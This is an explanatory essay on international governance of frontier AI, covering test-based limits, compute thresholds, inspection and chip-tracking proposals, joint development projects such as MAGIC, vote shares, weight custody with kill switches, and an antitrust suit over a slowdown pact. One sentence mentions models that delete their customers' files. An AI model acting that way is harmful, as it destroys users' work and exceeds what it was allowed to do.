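A *binding limit* forbids something, and usually needs inspectors to check that everyone complies. Inspectors may want a laboratory, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has near Vienna for analysing samples, but a limit depends mostly on law, money and the right to enter buildings.

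### From a test score to a law

Suppose a laboratory builds 100 simulated company networks and counts how many an AI model can break into without human help. A new model breaks into 24. Several things have to happen before that number has legal force.

Other laboratories must first repeat the test, and someone has to work out how much a score could vary by chance. If a model's true success rate is 20%, its score on 100 networks has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 networks, so any score between 12 and 28 would be unsurprising. With 1,600 networks, the same range would shrink to between 18% and 22%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the networks as independent, and many real networks share the same flaws.

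The model's score also has to be compared with what people can do without it. If skilled professionals break into 60 of the networks and ordinary criminals into 5, a model that breaks into 24 would make many criminals more dangerous. It would matter much less if ordinary criminals already managed 30. Researchers can measure how both groups perform, though recruiting criminals may be difficult.

Developers might then agree that any model scoring above 20 needs extra safeguards. This is a norm, and a company that ignores it risks only some embarrassment. Insurers and large customers may start to ask for the score, which makes ignoring the norm more expensive. Finally, a legislature may forbid the release of any model scoring above 20. The drafters have to decide which mistake they would rather risk, because a limit of 20 will block some safe models and a limit of 28 will let some dangerous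 ones through. A laboratory can describe this choice precisely but has no authority to make it. The law also needs an appeal procedure, a penalty and a way to check that the model on sale is the one the laboratory tested.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body that AI companies would fund and independent experts would mostly run. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, Hassabis wants to move quickly to requiring that models pass them before being sold in the United States. He wants the rules to cover models from any country but has not explained how the body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Developers that want American customers might comply, but those that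 give their weights away would have less reason to.

Legislators have so far avoided much of the measurement problem by regulating models according to the amount of computing used to train them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they use computing as a proxy. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This proxy is attractive because anyone can count operations in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

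### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

Ho and colleagues combine all three kinds of standard in one proposed institution, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. One of its two objectives is to spread and harmonise regulation. It would write safety standards that national regulators could adopt instead of writing their own, and help poorer countries apply them. Developers would then face similar rules everywhere, and foreign companies would be less likely to refuse to supply countries with weak rules.

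The other objective is to monitor compliance, which matters when states are tempted to undercut one another. Ho and colleagues describe several methods. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could check whether each country has adopted and enforced good rules, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Or it could detect and inspect large data centres itself. The more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is to get governments to agree to it.

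States would need a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest offering members access to advanced AI or computing, or restricting imports of AI from countries that lack the organisation's certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force. Many countries that are not full members follow its rules against money laundering because they see an advantage in doing so.

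One doubt about the plan is that international committees write standards slowly, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and freely available. A small group of like-minded countries could move faster, but other countries may be reluctant to adopt rules they had no part in writing. Inspections may also expose state secrets. Governments negotiated inspections for chemical weapons with difficulty, and failed to do so for biological weapons.

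### What the nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The usual model for the strictest kind of monitoring is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It sets standards, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material from civilian reactors to weapons. About nine in ten UN members belong to it.

The IAEA acquired its powers slowly. Belfield notes that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that governments did not agree on the model text for today's inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency began. The IAEA cannot punish a state that breaks its agreement, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)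 allows the same five countries to keep nuclear weapons, and the agency inspects only the civilian sites they offer. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

An exact copy of this arrangement for AI would inspect almost every country except the two that build most of the frontier models. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" presumably want those two inspected most.

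### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

Under Belfield's proposal, inspectors would monitor the training of AI models, which requires a huge building, a great deal of electricity and chips that very few companies can make. This addresses the objection that AI can't be controlled like uranium, which is heavy and rare, because a model is a file that anyone can copy. The chip supply chain may make AI easier to control than uranium, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

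Under the plan, national laws would first require companies to notify their government before a very large training run. Later, companies might have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. An International AI Agency, growing out of the safety institutes' joint work, would then harmonise the national rules and adopt standards agreed at international summits. It would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised, then add remote monitoring, and finally inspect data centres. Inspections might be limited to randomly chosen racks of chips to protect trade secrets.

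A second institution would give states a reason to comply. Under the NPT, members may export nuclear material or processing equipment only to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same principle to the most advanced AI chips, which are about one in 400,000 of all chips. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import them in large quantities. Stockpiling would not let a country escape the rule for long, because the chips soon become outdated.

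Enforcement would require knowing where the chips are. Belfield suggests numbering each chip and recording every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the chip's owner cannot speed it up, so if a chip that should be in Frankfurt were in Shanghai, its answer would reach a computer in Frankfurt nearly a tenth of a second late.

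Belfield takes seriously the criticism that controls encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to develop their own chips. States such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a rule that lets only some countries buy chips, as many states resent the NPT. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. This would make it easier to found but much less useful, because its members would inspect one another while China, their main competitor, trained models without restriction.

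The scheme assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and inspectors could not watch every building where someone might spend that much. Controlling chips would delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, although a four-year delay could be very valuable.

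### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some advocates of binding limits think the campaign for a CERN for AI uses up attention that should go to a treaty. They reason that the label covers three different projects, none of which is worth the effort.

One proposal is to pause frontier development and merge the leading companies into a single project. This would make AI safer, but the companies' leaders would never agree to it, and merging several established institutions is far harder than creating a new one. Another proposal is to build a new laboratory that trains its own models. Without a pause, it would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies, and so do little for safety. The third proposal is a centre for safety research, which would have no power to make companies use its findings.

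These advocates would rather ask openly for red lines, a short list of things no developer may do or build, and then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify compliance. They see this as the normal order. Governments agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer before they tightened specific controls, and the EU passed its AI Act before its AI Office existed. They also think red lines have momentum. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of the leading AI companies, signed an appeal for them in September 2025.

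The argument holds only if a catastrophe could be just months or years away and the main obstacle to preventing one is a lack of enforcement and political will rather than a lack of research.

If the danger is that close, a treaty may also arrive too late. CERN took almost five years to found, and the nuclear inspectors waited much longer for their full powers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) proposed an international agreement by the end of 2026, but governments have not reached one with less than a month left. The quickest action so far came from a single government. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune also found few rules and little transparency in the process, which makes it a poor example to follow.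 But the episode suggests that someone who expects a catastrophe within two years should spend most of their time in Washington and Beijing, whatever they think of treaties and laboratories.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can already be held to limits that outsiders can verify and audit. Governments also need no new science to require companies to report large training runs, keep a working off switch or admit outside testers. These measures are not compulsory everywhere mostly because some governments do not want them to be.

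Many of the proposed red lines concern what a model can do, and those are impossible to enforce until people agree how to measure it. Suppose a treaty forbids models that give "serious help" to someone building a biological weapon. One country's testers question a model for a week and get nothing useful, while another's, who are better at drawing out its abilities, get a great deal. Both teams are honest, but each government will believe its own, so the treaty would break down at the first accusation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the related point in February 2026 that agreeing on how to test systems and measure risk makes different countries' rules compatible, as quoted in Open's *Guterres Urges Science-Led Global Cooperation, Calls for Facts Over Hype*.

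The historical examples also support this reply more than they seem to. The IAEA opened in 1957 and the NPT followed in 1968, so the nuclear inspectorate existed eleven years before the red line. The diplomats who limited ozone-destroying chemicals could list the substances and count the tonnes because chemists already knew how to identify and measure them. The EU did legislate first and settle technical details later, but it has a Commission and a court to fill the gaps, and a new treaty would have neither.

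Companies could use this reply as an excuse to delay limits indefinitely, since they know best which doubts to raise about a test. A sensible compromise would be to start now with limits that need only counting or checking, while funding a measurement laboratory and setting a fixed date for adding limits on dangerous abilities. Such a laboratory would cost far less than one that trains frontier models. The charge of distraction is much stronger against a frontier laboratory. Even then, it depends on the two campaigns competing for the same people, but the officials who buy Europe's supercomputers are mostly not the ones who would negotiate an arms-control treaty.

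### Where governments and companies stand

Many governments now say they want an institution of this sort. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a short appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed it. The word "explore" commits them to very little, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal specifies no thresholds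 and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

Guterres has been pressing for more. In July, he opened a UN meeting in Geneva by calling AI an experiment on our own societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On 23 November, he asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. That is close to putting measurement first. But he leaves office at the new year and can only advise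 his successor to continue.

Fewer governments but more companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Canadian government's list in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. But the American treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Libnanews reports that the Japanese prime minister stressed that countries might monitor models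 in different ways.

Most of what the signatories promised is a conduct standard, and they set no limit on what anyone may build. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and include ways to interrupt their models, while governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories also want a common evaluation framework that draws on the work of the national institutes.

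The American government opposes most of this. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management but that the United States opposes any form of robust regulation. American companies have instead agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. This opposition is a problem for Belfield's chip treaty, which cannot work without American cooperation.

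In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate policy and help poorer countries use AI, and said little about inspection. Li has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross, so Chinese leaders do not reject limits in principle. Some of the country's developers see safety differently from Western advocates of control. TechCentral quotes the founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, as arguing that security comes from broad access to AI.

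The heads of the leading American companies are keener on an international regulator than their government is. At a summit in India in early 2026, both Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a body like the IAEA. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote in June that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. But their more detailed plans mostly give the United States the leading role. Hassabis's body would answer to the American government, Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. A company may sincerely want all its competitors restrained and still prefer a regulator in its own country.

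### The largest contributor's company fails

Suppose a standards setter exists and the United States pays a quarter of its budget. Its members have agreed that no one may release a model that can break into more than 20 of the 100 simulated networks. The leading American company submits its new model, which breaks into 41, a result too far above the limit to be due to chance.

The company will dispute the test. It may argue, perhaps correctly, that the tasks are unrealistic or that the testers used tools no customer would have. A second laboratory should therefore repeat the test, ideally without knowing whose model it is, although experienced testers would probably guess. The staff should then publish the result by a fixed date without asking the member states to approve it, because the company's government would lobby them before any vote.

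That government could also stop paying, as the United States did with the UN climate panel in 2017. A standards setter could protect itself by collecting several years' contributions in advance or by capping any one member's share at, say, a tenth. The cap would probably be worthwhile even though it would mean a smaller budget.

Enforcing the verdict is harder. The American government has shown that it can halt a model within days, but it acted on its own judgement and would not readily do so on a foreign body's. Other members could refuse to let the model into their markets, as Ho and colleagues suggest, but they would be giving up the best model available, possibly one that their banks need to find weaknesses in their own software. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that in June 2026 the leaders of the other large democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get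 around Trump's order that Anthropic block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Countries seeking access cannot easily threaten a boycott. They could not withhold chips either, since American companies design most of them.

The verdict might still have some effect inside the United States. Insurers could raise the company's premiums, cautious customers could delay buying, and a court hearing a claim for damages would ask why the company released a model that had failed. These pressures might lead the company to add safeguards and request another test. The version with safeguards might break into only 15 networks, while the original, still capable of breaking into 41, stays on the company's own computers, where staff use it and thieves might try to steal it. The members would have to decide whether their limit applies to the product or to the underlying model, and it would be better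 to decide before any company fails.

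## The joint developer, first form: one worldwide project for the most advanced AI

A standards setter can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but the company may still keep the model on its own computers. Some people want one international project, rather than companies, to build frontier models. They disagree about who should belong to it, how fast it should go and how much anyone else could still build.

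### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would put safety first, guard its work as closely as a nuclear weapons programme is guarded, and share the benefits among its member states.

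The project's monopoly depends on members outlawing training runs elsewhere above a limit, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would have to block any above the limit. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to states that stayed outside the project or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

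MAGIC would work slowly. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and look for designs whose behaviour they could understand and limit. They would build something more capable only after proving the existing model safe, and would stop if they could not. The first products would probably be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold. Staff would work in isolated teams on computers with no internet connection, accept monitoring of their private lives, and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

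*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) adds an emergency system. It would detect signs of danger, alert the responsible officials and use a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long this takes.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet for safer designs, so MAGIC might produce nothing powerful for years. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill everybody would accept that delay, but governments that joined for the benefits might be less patient. The proposal leaves political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and later combine them in a treaty.

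### Brundage's growing coalition

Brundage starts with cooperation instead of a ban. A small coalition of companies and countries would grow until it led the field. It would first build secure chips and data centres, because the largest AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones that governments run are small. Companies might share guards and electricity there while keeping separate chips. They would next pool their safety research, attack one another's models to find faults, and agree on tests and acceptable risks for building more capable models. Only then would they combine their computing, engineers and trade secrets to train AI well beyond human ability. Finally, the project would share the results through remote access, weaker models in secure data centres and perhaps some open weights.

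The project would need to be able to protect everyone's methods before pooling them, because otherwise it would mostly help thieves. Brundage wants the highest level on RAND's five-level security scale. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, no company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

Nobody would have to take a large risk first. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage leaves open how companies would make money from the results.

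### Two plans led by the United States

Brundage hopes that every country will eventually join and thinks the coalition will soon have to address the question of China. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has too many military uses and spies would have too much to steal. The alternative is a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. It would absorb the leading companies instead of competing with them, though it would not be a worldwide project.

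Under Belfield's plan, the partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one pilot model. If that went well, it would build larger clusters and take in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps because chip makers would sell their best products only to the partnership for a time. The precedent is the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme in which allies share the costs, though Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for overruns.

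Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoidance of a race, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one author's judgements, and the one on feasibility could outweigh all the others.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies more power. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, four countries that matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan matters even more, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding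 group so that China might join later.

The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Members could train models outside it with up to 10²⁷ operations. They would need permission for anything larger, and inspectors would check that the model was not learning to do AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all trade related to AI. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and does not intend to develop it further.

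### Does racing make developers careless?

All four plans rest on the argument that racing leads developers to neglect safety and that a merger would end the race. By the same argument, people could secure and govern a single project, and find and stop anyone who built outside it.

Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each could spend six more months on testing. If both test, neither loses customers, but if only one does, the other takes the market. Each therefore has a reason to release now, even though both would prefer to test. A company two years ahead could test for six months and still be first, which is why Brundage wants one project with a large lead.

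People in the industry report this pressure themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, mentions a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, argued that competition could make it harder to put safety first, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

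These people were in a position to know, and their statements were unflattering to their employers. But we can't tell from those statements how much testing the companies have skipped. Competition can also improve safety, since customers dislike models that delete their files and rivals publicize each other's failures. The race argument is strongest for dangers that customers would never notice, such as a model that helps a stranger make a weapon.

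### Would a merger end the race?

New competitors keep appearing. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 independent AI laboratories that started within two years and raised a combined $23 billion. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind merged and slowed down, these laboratories would have a good opportunity to catch up, and could probably hire some of the merged companies' unhappy star researchers. A merger therefore needs something like MAGIC's ban or Belfield's exclusive supply of chips.

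The American-led plans would also exclude China, at least at first, and so turn a race between companies into a race between blocs. Belfield expects the allies' advantage in chips and talent to give them time to work on safety. Forethought would even accept getting AGI sooner, because larger training runs would give the project a bigger lead and so the freedom to pause at dangerous moments. This could work if the lead were that large and the members used it to slow down, but a government that believes it is ahead may prefer to extend its lead.

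China might also feel threatened. Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten it less than an American one, because a president could not secretly persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack. That would reassure China if the allies had to agree, but in Belfield's design the American government decides and the machines are on American soil, so Chinese planners might not see much difference.

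### Could anyone catch a secret project?

The answer depends heavily on the limit. The table assumes the same chips as the earlier example of a shared cluster.

| Chips | Time to reach MAGIC's limit (10²⁴) | Time to reach Forethought's limit (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

A hundred chips in a basement could exceed MAGIC's limit in under ten months, so the inspectorate enforcing the ban would have to monitor a great many buildings. EUROPA, the open model that the EU is supporting, would probably exceed the limit about thirty times over. Forethought's limit is far easier to police, because only an enormous site could reach it in a useful time, but it would allow outsiders to build models that MAGIC's supporters consider much too dangerous.

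Any fixed limit becomes looser as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations now achieve what took about 3 × 10²⁵ three years ago, when Hausenloy and colleagues wrote. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵, so the limit would already let anyone with the right methods build an equal of GPT-4, the kind of model MAGIC's researchers were supposed to start with. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, but the ban would then cover ever smaller computers.

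Brundage replies that the project would stay ahead anyway, since it would have more computing power, more engineers and everyone's pooled methods. Its own AI could also help find rivals, for example by detecting that a group of scientists had stopped publishing. A large lead helps less if some abilities are dangerous even in AI systems far behind the most advanced ones. Brundage suspects that the ability to design new biological weapons is one of them, and suggests that the project help build physical defences.

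Finding a secret project is also easier than stopping it. Losing AI-related trade might deter a small country, but it might not deter China, which is building its own supply of chips, or a future American government that had left the project.

### One target instead of five

Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing a frontier model from any given company. With five companies and independent attempts, the chance of at least one successful theft in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% chance, and it could afford better defences. But a successful theft from the single project would give the thieves the best model in the world, while a theft from one of five companies might give them a weaker one.

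Having many member countries makes security harder. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who became perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Other Soviet spies in the project were American, so excluding foreigners would not have solved the problem. Under proper security, laboratory staff might have to work without windows or personal phones and get permission to attend conferences abroad, and some good researchers would leave.

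Scientific mistakes are a worse problem for a single project than theft is. If five companies try five ways of controlling their models, one company's bad idea may fail where the others can see it. In a single project, everyone might share the bad idea. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories with separate scientific leadership. That would restore some variety but add more sites to guard, which seems a worthwhile trade, at least for safety research.

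The monopoly that ends the race could also give its owners enormous power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that if AI began to improve very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The usual reply is that the leading companies or a single state might otherwise get this power with fewer restraints. Brundage would keep the machines together but spread the decisions about them. The public would have input on the models' behaviour, and randomly selected people might make some of the choices, though how much these safeguards help depends on who can overrule them.

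### Votes

Intelsat offers a precedent for sharing power with a dominant member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% in 1964. The rules kept the American share above 50.5%, so nothing could pass against its will. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over some Europeans. For certain matters, such as a budget or a launch, this additional share fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

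Governments negotiated Intelsat's first agreement in two years, partly because they meant it to be temporary. A permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973. By then Intelsat covered the world and Europeans had learned much about satellites. AI is a harder case because its military value is greater and private companies own most of the technology.

Under the plan for AI, the United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that respected the limit would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, deploying a model or setting its basic values, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

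Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds on its own. Only the rule about the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that rule. This is presumably an oversight, but allied negotiators would be wise to check that the final treaty includes it.

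### Who holds the weights?

MAGIC would keep its weights at its own guarded site. Belfield's clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, which might later allow licensed companies or public bodies in allied countries to hold copies of the weights.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could read them. Cryptographers have long known how to share a key this way. In one standard method, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, any six points determine it and therefore the key, but five points are compatible with every possible key. Congress might object that six allies could open the weights without the United States, but requiring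 a second key held by the United States would prevent that.

The bigger weakness is that a model has to be unlocked to run. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but Brundage noted that these could not hold a full-sized frontier model, so whoever controlled the building might copy the weights from working machines. For this reason, Forethought would put only half the computing in the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. Belfield discusses chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a digital signature. These chips would give each party a veto over new training but would not protect a finished model.

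### Why would anyone join?

The nearest precedent, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Brundage sees two differences with AI. Companies rather than armies developed frontier AI, and advanced chips depend on very few suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Neither difference would make the United States and China trust each other. China might join Forethought's project as an ordinary member, but it is hard to see why it would buy a minority share in a project its rivals had founded.

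American allies have clearer reasons, since they could otherwise end up with no influence over AGI. The United States would get help with the cost, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training runs could need a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city of a million people and costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If Washington still refused to share, the allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. Forethought thinks such threats would become plausible only when governments believed AGI was close. The American government now opposes international control of AI and has tried to keep some of its most advanced models from foreigners, including allies.

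The companies are another obstacle. Buying them would cost trillions, and a government that seized them would face years of lawsuits. Belfield and Forethought would therefore leave them in private hands and pay them to do the work. The company that won the contract would benefit, but its competitors would lose their main business, and a minority share in the project might not make up for that loss. Brundage thinks companies might still join to escape harsher regulation, or because their leaders thought it was right.

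Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes several weeks of talks among the three companies in September 2026. Amodei had proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the laboratories, and Altman supported the idea. This resembles the early part of Brundage's plan. The talks seem to have concerned safety rather than a general slowdown, and nobody has reported any discussion of a merger.

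### The antitrust obstacle

Even talking about a slowdown proved legally risky. Huamani reports that on 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to their lawsuit, Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

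The subscribers argue that their subscriptions are worth less because the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) names the case as Buist v. Anthropic and notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. That reliance may be the complaint's weakness, since executives can like the same idea without making a deal. SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from the others and invoke arbitration, but *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused the separation. The ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

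Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition authorities. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption the industry wanted as broad.

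Others think the waiver is unnecessary. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests, and several experts pointed out that the antitrust authorities already let companies share information about cybersecurity. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract companies' data. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover an agreement on the speed of AI development.

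The two sides partly have different activities in mind. Warning rivals about a dangerous ability is probably already legal under antitrust law. An agreement to slow down is much riskier legally, because it limits what customers can buy. Merging the leading developers and banning everyone else would deliberately create a monopoly, and could hardly go ahead without a new law. But a government willing to sign a treaty like MAGIC's could also change its competition law. Antitrust is therefore a greater obstacle to Brundage's gradual approach, in which companies begin to cooperate before any such treaty exists.

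### The host government demands the model

Suppose the nine founders have set up Forethought's project, and in 2030 it trains a model that can defeat most computer defences. The American president declares an emergency and orders the company that runs the American sites to give the model's weights to the armed forces.

The allies could do little under Belfield's design because the American government would already be in charge. They could threaten to leave, but that would work best before the model exists. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but they had no part in its decisions and could not get the bomb from the Americans after the war.

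In Forethought's project, the company is supposed to refuse the president until six founders agree, but its managers are probably American and could go to prison for refusing. Although the encrypted copy of the AI in storage would be useless to the president, a copy running at an American site could be used, so the allied leaders would have to use their kill switches before anyone copied it.

They might have little time. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in 27 minutes. Limiting the project's outgoing data to 10 megabits a second would stretch that to more than 18 days. That would leave time to consult by telephone, but the limit would not stop engineers from taking the weights directly from the machines.

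If any one founder could use the kill switch alone, an angry prime minister or a thief with the right codes could shut down a model that hospitals depended on. Requiring three founders to act together would be safer, provided they could reach one another within minutes.

A site in Singapore would reduce the risk that the host government seizes the model. Singapore would gain less from seizing it and would have to fear retaliation from both the United States and China. But it might be unable to defend the site against either of them.

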